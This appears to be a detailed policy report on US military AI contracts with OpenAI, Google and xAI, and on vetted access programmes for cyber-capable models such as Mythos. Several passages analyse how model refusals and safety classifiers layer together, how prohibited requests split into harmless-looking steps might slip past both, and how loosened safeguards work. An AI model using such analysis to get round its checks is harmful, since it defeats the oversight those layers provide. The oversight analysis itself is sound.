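The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed, final version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, one of Michael's aides, suggested the document might be a draft but said he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. No corrected contract appears to have come out since.

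OpenAI's denial is probably true, because it is specific and lying would be reckless when the government has promised to release the real contract. The evidence against it is that The Intercept had asked only for final documents, none of the released pages is marked as a draft, and the government's own lawyer vouched for the document. But a records office can pull the wrong file, and the lawyer may have relied on that office for the confirmation. The signatures show only that the parties agreed to something called P00003, and a draft and a final version could both have had that name.

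The Pentagon's denial is narrower. Its spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". That could be true even if P00003 contained the phrase and a later modification replaced it. Neither denial covers how often the models refuse, and OpenAI could reject a clause about refusal rates and still build a model that refuses less.

The next modification, P00004, is the classified agreement of 27 February. It has the same heading about mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. The project therefore seems to have continued, whatever happened to the disputed definition.

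P00004 also allows OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes their job as helping government staff set up and use the system. This is customer support, and engineers whose job is to make the model useful to a command may be badly placed to police its use. The government blacked out all of a section headed "System Oversight", which might give OpenAI's safety researchers a role in oversight or give the Department power over the safety stack. The Intercept found no such section in the papers for Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements, so the comparison means little so far.

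The March additions can't be in P00004, which predates them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had not yet formally signed the revised agreement. HigherGov, a procurement database, dates the record's last change to 31 March, but it is unclear whether that change was the signing. In July Warren asked Hegseth for the full contract and asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as on 28 February.

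HigherGov also lists the contract as an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from many procurement rules. This makes OpenAI's claim that it could terminate for a breach more plausible. Under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually can't terminate because the government broke the terms, but the parties to an other transaction can negotiate that right. OpenAI has not published the clause that would show whether it negotiated one.

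### Fewer refusals with a working safety stack

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". That may be right about the model, but the system around it could still have safeguards, because refusals come from training and the safety stack is separate software.

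If an officer asked for help ranking targets for drone strikes, a mission model would answer, whereas the consumer version of ChatGPT declined a similar request from The Intercept. A classifier would check the request and the answer for signs of a prohibited use, find none and let the answer through. If the officer then asked for files on thousands of Americans, built from purchased location data, the model might comply, but the classifier could block the result.

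This would be a sensible way to divide the work. The public GPT-5.2 refused nearly all the questions from EdgeRunner's veterans, though probably few of them crossed OpenAI's three red lines. OpenAI could aim a classifier more narrowly than that.

Without refusals, the model no longer acts as a second barrier, so prohibited requests that the classifier misses are more likely to succeed. If a classifier misses one prohibited request in ten and the model independently refuses nine in ten of those, one prohibited request in a hundred succeeds, compared with one in ten if the model never refuses. The real difference would probably be smaller than tenfold, since wording that gets past the classifier may also get past the model.

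OpenAI promised not to supply "guardrails off" or "non-safety trained" models, and said it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards". A model trained to refuse only a few prohibited uses could satisfy all of these statements. It would also be consistent with Evans's statement to The Intercept that OpenAI's tools support legitimate national security work while refusing uses that cross the red lines.

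A target for refusals could still weaken the safety stack if the Department counted answers blocked by classifiers as refusals, because OpenAI would then have a reason to relax its classifiers too. An officer who needs an answer is no better off when a classifier withholds it than when the model declines, so the Department might count both. The disputed definition refers only to the models, which is mildly reassuring.

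Refusal rates alone would not show whether the safeguards work. A tester would need to put the same requests to the public model, the mission model alone, and the mission model with its safety stack. Half the requests might be ordinary military work and the rest attempts to cross the red lines, including some split into many harmless-looking steps. If the arrangement works, the mission model will answer nearly all the ordinary requests, and the full system will still stop most of the prohibited ones.

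The tester would also need records of who can change the classifiers and what happened after past alerts. The best evidence of OpenAI's discretion would be a case where OpenAI blocked a use the Department considered lawful and the Department accepted the decision.

### Use since the spring

The Pentagon made little or no use of the agreement at first. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times explainer, reported that as of 7 March OpenAI's technology was part of a Pentagon pilot but was not yet in use on classified systems. This probably refers only to OpenAI's direct work for the Pentagon, since its models had already been in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud for more than a year. Poulson reports that Anthropic, not OpenAI, supplied the language model for Maven, Palantir's targeting system, during the war with Iran.

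On 1 May the Department listed OpenAI among eight companies whose technology it would deploy on its Impact Level 6 and "Impact Level 7" networks. The military's standard scale ends at 6, which covers Secret data, so "Impact Level 7" presumably means Top Secret. By September, The Intercept had described the companies' tools as "now deployed" across classified networks, and the Department had moved most of its classified work off Claude. OpenAI probably received some of that work, but there is no public figure for its share.

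Spending records don't help much. The Department announced the 2025 contract as worth $200 million, but HigherGov's record, last changed on 31 March, shows that the Department has committed only $1,999,999, one dollar more than at the start. The Department may pay for classified use through another contract, such as one with a cloud company, or there may have been very little use by that date.

The rollout of OpenAI's unclassified product suggests that deployment can be slow. OpenAI announced ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February and by June expected to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It opened on 31 August after months of security testing (Nextgov, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). A classified version would presumably need at least as much testing, though the Department may have given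 it priority as it moved work off Claude. By September, OpenAI's safety stack could have been handling classified requests for anywhere from a few weeks to several months.

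## Google, xAI and the other suppliers of 2026

Companies besides OpenAI also took over some of Claude's classified work. Emil Michael said on 10 September that everything on Maven, Palantir's targeting system, had moved to other models months earlier. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both of them" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

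Michael had argued for excluding Anthropic, so his comparison means little without test results. He was more convincing when he said that relying on any single model is a mistake because the leading model changes so often. The Department of War now has eight suppliers for its classified networks, but most of their terms are much less public than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### The prototype contracts of July 2025

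The current agreements grew out of four contracts, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced them on 14 July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). Each allows the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million. When DefenseScoop asked whether the Pentagon had ordered anything yet, an official wouldn't say (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*).

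According to contract papers that The Intercept obtained in 2026, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", and to exchange information with the military. The military could give them test questions based on its own work, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would brief officials on what their current models could do and what to expect from the next ones, and would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through simulated crises. Google also agreed to report on how US adversaries use AI and to hold seminars on responsible AI use.

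This exchange could help a developer reduce a model's refusals without seeing a classified prompt. If the military supplies a few hundred realistic test questions, the developer can see which ones its model refuses and train the next version to answer them. The contracts describe something similar, an "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

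Anthropic signed this wording too. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such close work casts doubt on the limits the companies say they place on the military. The phrase "autonomous systems" doesn't by itself contradict those limits, since it would cover a self-driving supply truck. But it suggests that the companies knew early on how close the work might come to weapons.

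The companies also promised to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute called this a conflict of interest. The Pentagon has good reason to ask developers, since they are the first to learn what a new model can do, but relying on their answers alone would be unwise.

### Testing before buying

DefenseScoop asked in 2025 how the Pentagon had checked the four companies' models before signing. An official replied that the Department would assess "both the opportunities and risks" during the prototype work, and declined to say more. This suggests that most of the testing was to come after the purchase. That is defensible for a prototype, which is partly meant to show whether the models work, but less reassuring if the prototype then gradually passes into daily use.

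Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the official had missed an easy chance to explain the testing without revealing anything sensitive. He also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government examine the models much more thoroughly. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. The other three companies didn't respond.

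Khlaaf objected that the contracts had been arranged much faster than proper testing allows, and that the Department had recently halved its office for operational testing. Her example was Grok, which had praised Hitler shortly before the award. She attributed this to xAI's change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request. A company can make such a change in minutes without retraining the model, so a test from the week before would not have caught it. Whoever writes Grok's system prompt on a classified network therefore has considerable power over how it behaves, but it isn't public whether xAI, the Department or a contractor does so.

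The federal court in San Francisco has since found that the Department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use. They presumably do the same for Gemini and Grok, but no comparable record exists. The "months of security testing" that Defense One reported for the Pentagon's ChatGPT may have mostly concerned data protection rather than whether the answers are right.

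### Eight companies on the classified networks

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War announced agreements with seven companies on the morning of 1 May 2026 and added Oracle a few hours later. The seven were SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. According to the Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, all eight are to put their technology on the Secret and Top Secret networks "for lawful operational use".

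The Department gained fewer frontier models than the list suggests. OpenAI, Google and xAI make their own frontier models. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly because they own the clouds that other companies' models run on, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not publicly released any model by July.

Some of the agreements predated the May announcement. OpenAI's and xAI's dated from February, and Google had signed four days before the announcement. It isn't clear whether the announcement changed any of their terms or only listed the agreements together.

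### What Google and xAI agreed to

Google signed its deal for classified military work at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google confirmed that it had amended its contract to give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model and receive answers. Nearly all other details of the deal come from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that this report relied on an anonymous source and that the full contract is classified.

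Even less information is available about xAI. A defence official confirmed its agreement with the Pentagon in Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), which also reports that the company accepted "all lawful use". xAI did not comment.

In the table, "documented" means that an official text is public, and "reported" means that the term comes from unnamed sources.

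| Term | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "Lawful operational use" (documented); "any lawful government purpose" (reported) | "Lawful operational use" (documented); "all lawful use" (reported) |
| Surveillance and autonomous weapons | Neither should happen "without appropriate human oversight and control" (reported) | Unknown |
| Changing the safeguards | Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks (reported) | Unknown |
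| Objecting to a use | Google has no right to "control or veto" lawful decisions (reported) | Unknown |
| Seeing the use | Unknown | Unknown |
| Withdrawing the model | Unknown | Unknown |

Google's limit on surveillance and weapons is weak even as reported. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes both sides as agreeing that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans or weapons without "appropriate" human oversight. Like OpenAI's March clause on purchased data, this states an understanding instead of a prohibition. The oversight condition may also apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case Google has accepted mass surveillance of Americans as long as somebody supervises it. The reported text doesn't define "appropriate" or set a minimum time for human review. Americans for Responsible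 Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, on the theory that a person with less time than that is only rubber-stamping the machine's choice.

Lawyers who compared the known terms thought Google's were looser than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee something about domestic surveillance, while Google's did not (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He read Google's terms as requiring it to remove any technical safeguard that blocks something lawful the government wants to do. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over its safeguards. Bullock added that unpublished parts of OpenAI's contract might undermine its assurances, so the two contracts may differ less than they appear to.

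Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, supported part of the account when he wrote on X that Google "affirms it can't veto usage, commits to modify safety filters at government request". He said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He may have seen the terms or been repeating the press report.

The filter clause might achieve less than either side expects. In EdgeRunner's tests, the public Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals seem to have come almost entirely from the model itself rather than a separate filter. If the classified Gemini behaves the same way, the Pentagon could have every filter switched off and still get nearly all the refusals. Google would have to train a different version to remove them. The reported duty to adjust "safety settings" might cover retraining, though the phrase more naturally describes something an operator can change without it.

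The public Grok 4 refused nearly half of EdgeRunner's questions, despite Grok's reputation for permissiveness. xAI has reportedly accepted "all lawful use," but the Pentagon may still get a model that refuses some of those questions.

It is also unclear whether either company can see how the military uses its model. The released contract papers don't include their classified-network agreements. API access doesn't settle the question, because whoever runs the server could record every request, but on an air-gapped network Google would need cleared staff inside to read the records. Nobody has reported that Google negotiated such a role, as OpenAI says it did for its own staff.

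### Google's employees

In a letter that became public on 27 April, a few hours before Google signed the deal, hundreds of its employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported over 600 signatories, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents. A week later, a DeepMind researcher put the number of signatories at around a thousand.

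Their main argument, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, was that Google can't monitor what happens on an air-gapped network, so "trust us" becomes the only protection against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. This objection is stronger than a general dislike of military work because it applies even to people who support the reported limits. The DeepMind researcher raised a separate problem, telling Nolan that Google has neither trained nor evaluated its general-purpose models for such uses.

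Google defended the deal publicly without discussing its terms. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said the company was proud to support national security and listed logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The reported contract permits much more than these uses. The spokesperson also told Axios that Google remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human ...", which repeats the contract's ambiguity. In a memo to staff, Google said that it "proudly" works with the military but, according to the researcher, never acknowledged the agreement.

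A similar protest had worked in 2018, when Google gave up its part in Project Maven, which then used AI to analyse drone footage, and published a pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It removed the pledge in February 2025. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had since made organising harder by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that job cuts had weakened employees' bargaining position. Management could now also point to Anthropic as a warning of what might happen to a company that refused. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that one director resigned over the contracts in June, but the agreement remained in place.

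Google still turns down some military work. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google evidently still decides which products it builds for the military, but if the reported terms are right, it has given up control over how the military uses its general-purpose model.

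### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon users of these companies' models access them on an unclassified network. GenAI.mil, the Department's AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, and the Department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are at Impact Level 5, so they can handle sensitive documents but nothing classified.

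Portal users need the Department's standard identity card and a connection to its unclassified network, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon's New Gemini-Powered AI Tool Rolls Out of the Gate* (2025). Neither requires a security clearance. The portal is open to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At most about 2.4 million people in the Department's records had access to classified information early in fiscal 2026, so several hundred thousand potential users probably lack that access.

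The GenAI.mil portal passed one million users within two months and 1.3 million by May. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports almost 1.7 million in early July. These are counts of people who have used the portal, perhaps only once.

The versions on the portal differ slightly from the public ones. The Department describes ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs", and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls it a custom version whose safeguards support "all lawful uses". OpenAI keeps the data inside the government's systems and doesn't train its public models on it. For Grok, the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* lists reusable "playbooks" and a choice between fast and more careful answers.

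Features like these don't show that the models refuse less. The evidence that they do is one sentence in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (February 2026). It reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift "the guardrails that apply to ordinary users" for their Pentagon work. At the time, all three were supplying only unclassified systems. The article doesn't explain whether the guardrails were contract terms, filters or trained refusals. If the companies lifted only contract terms, a sergeant asking about explosives might get the same refusal on GenAI.mil as on the consumer version.

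Even on the narrowest reading, the companies offered the Pentagon different terms for users who are not on a classified network and may have no clearance. These users all work for the Pentagon or have a contract with it. The stakes are lower in unclassified work. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called the lawful-use requirement hardly relevant to such work, and much of what people do on the portal is paperwork such as travel forms.

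The tailored versions also do less than the public ones in some ways. An official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that it could finish in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official said GenAI.mil had no API and couldn't work inside an email inbox, and complained of being unable to build agents. The Department has said that users of the portal deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, so perhaps the official meant a more capable kind.

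### What Congress has asked for

Members of Congress have asked for the classified agreements but apparently have not received them. Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth in March and again on 6 July. In the July letter, she complained that earlier requests had produced no details beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July, and any changes either side had proposed during negotiations. She also asked how the Department compares the accuracy of suppliers' models and why it chose Reflection.

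Her most pointed question was whether the Department had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms than it offered Anthropic. If it had, its position that no supplier may set limits beyond the law would look selectively applied. There is some reason to think it was, because OpenAI's March clause on commercially purchased data probably goes beyond the law.

No reply to Warren appears to be public, and as a member of the Senate's minority party she can't compel one. The Department may have briefed some members privately, as it often does on classified matters. Still, The Intercept obtained far more information through its lawsuit than Warren says Congress received in response to its requests.

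Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* reports that Democratic senators asked defence officials in September to look into faulty AI-assisted operations. On 29 October Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on two House committees, wrote to President Trump to request a closed briefing by 11 November. They cited press reports that he had spent hours consulting Grok in December 2025, partly about how Venezuelans would react to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that they wanted to discuss the White House's own contracts with AI suppliers, its security controls and any past incidents.

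A Senate bill proposed by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their models' weights and how their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. The companies would have to report a serious security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours and a material flaw in a model within seven days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

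The four contracts of 2025 meet the threshold if the Department counts their $200 million ceilings, but OpenAI's would fall far short if the Department counted only the about $2 million committed by the end of March. The companies would report to the Pentagon about their own security, but they would not have to tell Congress how the Pentagon uses their models or which safeguards it has asked them to change.

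## Looser models for uncleared agencies, companies and security researchers

AI developers have also loosened their safeguards for customers other than the Pentagon. In 2025 Anthropic adjusted access to Claude for a public health agency. In April 2026 it gave an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills to about 50 companies and other organisations. By the end of that month Anthropic and OpenAI were both running verified-access programmes for cybersecurity, which give civilian users who pass checks a model with fewer restrictions in that field. The published rules for these arrangements don't require a security clearance.

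### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The public version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The California court's ruling doesn't describe them, but they may well have concerned how diseases spread, because Anthropic's public policy bars work on making biological agents more transmissible, and an agency that tracks outbreaks has to ask about transmission constantly.

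Anthropic said its solution let the agency use Claude in a way "appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The CDC's mission explains why its staff would ask about dangerous pathogens, and its expertise is a reason to expect them to handle the answers competently. Both describe the organisation, and the court mentions no check on individual employees in its account.

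Vetting an institution saves the developer from investigating thousands of people, because the institution has already hired them, knows what they work on and can dismiss them. Vetting the institution also addresses whether a user has a professional reason to ask about viruses, which a clearance investigation does not cover.

The drawback is that everyone with an account is trusted because the institution is. Unless the CDC limits the adjusted version to certain teams, an accountant can get the same answers as a virologist, and so can a thief with the accountant's password. The developer has to rely on the agency's internal controls, which it probably can't inspect.

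The government's lawyers cited the episode repeatedly as evidence against Anthropic. The court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the company had limited the model maliciously or carelessly, or that the agency disliked the fix. The fix may have been slow, since Dario Amodei told Emil Michael that the problem was "now almost resolved" in an email exchange that began in December 2025. The CDC was also an easy case because its existence and its work are well known. A developer that gets the same request from an unknown biotechnology company has much more to check.

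### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It is a general-purpose model, but according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to the machine. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

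Project Glasswing gave the model to organisations that could repair such flaws before attackers had similar tools. Its eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so the early members had little reason to limit their scans.

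On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations where an attack on their code could be catastrophic. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

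Anthropic therefore selected members mainly by how badly they needed protection, then checked that they could keep the model safe. A clearance investigation starts with whether a person is trustworthy. Requiring a US clearance would also have excluded most of the foreign members' staff, since only US citizens can hold one, with rare exceptions.

Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they included NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Without a full list, outsiders can't check whether Anthropic applied its criterion consistently or favoured its customers. This matters because organisations had spent two months lobbying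 the company for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to do this work.

By Anthropic's count, the early members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. That is a strong argument for giving them the model, but it also suggests that 200 members was far too few. Anthropic agreed, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It did not widen access that far because it had not yet developed safeguards that could reliably separate defensive from offensive work, and it believed no other developer had either.

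### Federal agencies and Mythos

Civilian agencies also wanted Mythos, although President Trump had ordered them in February to stop using Anthropic's products. A judge temporarily blocked that order in March. In mid-April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), told officials at Cabinet departments by email that OMB was setting up protections that would let agencies begin using the model, according to Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

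OMB quickly played this down. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office had no policy process under way on the subject (*OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’*, 2026). Barbaccia wrote in the email that the administration was working with model providers and the intelligence community on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model". This is consistent with the denial if OMB was studying the question but had approved nothing. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House and Anthropic were meanwhile discussing terms under which agencies might join.

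Eight weeks later, agency technology leaders said they still had no clear direction from the White House on how to get or use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). At about that time, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, got full access to Mythos Preview. The White House had still not set clear parameters for its use, according to *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By early July, CISA was reportedly scanning government code for bugs with Mythos (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

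The NSA had the newer Mythos 5, but parts of the agency lost access to it in June. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The NSA is part of the Department of War, whose components had orders to remove the company's products.

These reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, but they are consistent. NSA staff hold some of the highest clearances in government, yet some of them lost access to the model in the same month that a civilian agency gained it, even though their clearances had not changed. The difference was which department they worked for and that department's relationship with the supplier.

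### The June withdrawal

On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed a different test, based on nationality. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, as a version for the general public that blocked most potentially harmful security work. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

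The government eased the controls in stages. About two weeks later it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations, according to Moon (2026) in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) describes these as more than 100 "trusted" American organisations. Project Glasswing had about 200 members at the time, so many of them, particularly the foreign ones, probably still had no access. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 1 July in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the department was lifting the controls on both models.

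The episode shows most clearly how quickly a developer can withdraw a model it hosts itself. By contrast, copies of Claude kept running on classified networks for months after Anthropic was excluded from the Pentagon. A quick withdrawal is useful against a misbehaving customer, but here it also cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that customers in allied countries, including governments, got no warning and had no remedy under their contracts. A water company halfway through repairing its software, for example, would have had to finish with a weaker model.

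*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it did not disclose, and that lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". The government has since gained a more regular role through Anthropic's programme, which now reviews every applicant for the least restricted level of access "in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic doesn't say which agency takes part, what that agency checks or whether it can veto an applicant.

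### From a closed group to an application form

Anthropic next let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without letting them prompt it directly. From 21 August, business customers could have the model scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs but cannot ask for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly.

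This reduces the need to vet each user, but a detailed description of a flaw is still useful to an attacker as well as to the person fixing it. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, and the protection depends partly on how well it can enforce that restriction.

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to individual applicants through an enlarged Cyber Verification Program, and moved existing Glasswing members to the programme's highest level. The programme started in April with weaker Claude models and now covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as well as the recent Opus and Sonnet models. An independent researcher with a subscription costing about $20 a month can apply to use a successor to the model that Anthropic withheld from the public six months earlier, although Mythos costs extra on the cheapest paid plan.

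Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, according to Liu in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. If so, Anthropic loosens the model for approved users mainly by changing the safety classifiers around it. For Claude Gov, by contrast, Anthropic trained the model to refuse less and also relaxed the contract. Members of the civilian programme must still follow the full public usage policy.

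### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sorts applicants by the work they do. Much of the programme concerns penetration testing, in which someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weak points, and red teaming, in which a group imitates a real attacker more fully. The table summarises the rules.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
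|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a reported flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Authorised high-risk testing of systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
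| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying must also prove who they are. All applicants describe the security work they want to do.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence of competence. A testing firm can, for instance, show an accreditation or recent credit for a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and provide a recent contract, report or client reference. A company's own red team must show that its employer runs a serious security programme and that someone with authority approves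 each test in advance.

These checks are more relevant to the work than a clearance. A background investigator asks about an applicant's debts and foreign relatives, whereas Anthropic asks whether the applicant has done this job before. The two processes overlap only in that organisations seeking the upper levels must attest that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic doesn't publish a standard for those checks, and a commercial search for criminal convictions could be much shallower than the government's investigation.

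Government red teams apply on similar terms. They give the team's name and leader, confirm that they have authority for each test, and provide certificates, published work or a redacted report. The published requirements don't mention clearances, so they don't exempt cleared teams.

At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also bars any request with a stated malicious purpose. In a reply reproduced by Fintable (2026), Anthropic's safeguards team told one member that developing ransomware stays blocked whatever the member's status. Approval in cybersecurity doesn't loosen the safeguards in biology or any other field.

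Anthropic warns approved users that classifiers may still block permitted work and that the model itself may refuse it. It isn't clear how the classifiers distinguish permitted attacks from prohibited ones, since the code for an authorised test of a company's network may be identical to the code for a criminal break-in. Presumably the classifiers can rule out the extreme cases, and the company relies on knowing who the user is for everything else.

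Glasswing's members are a slightly odd fit for Specialized Access. Anthropic chose them because so many people depend on their software, but it says the level is for teams that carry out high-risk offensive tests and that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. Some members may therefore have more access than a new applicant in their position would get.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added more levels in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now part of Daybreak, a set of security products. The programme has two levels, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced testing and research.

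Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red by exception. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan and pass an identity check that involves a government ID. They must also sign in with a physical security key, a small device that stops an attacker from getting in with only a stolen password. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported a 1 September deadline for the keys, but OpenAI later gave existing members until 1 October.

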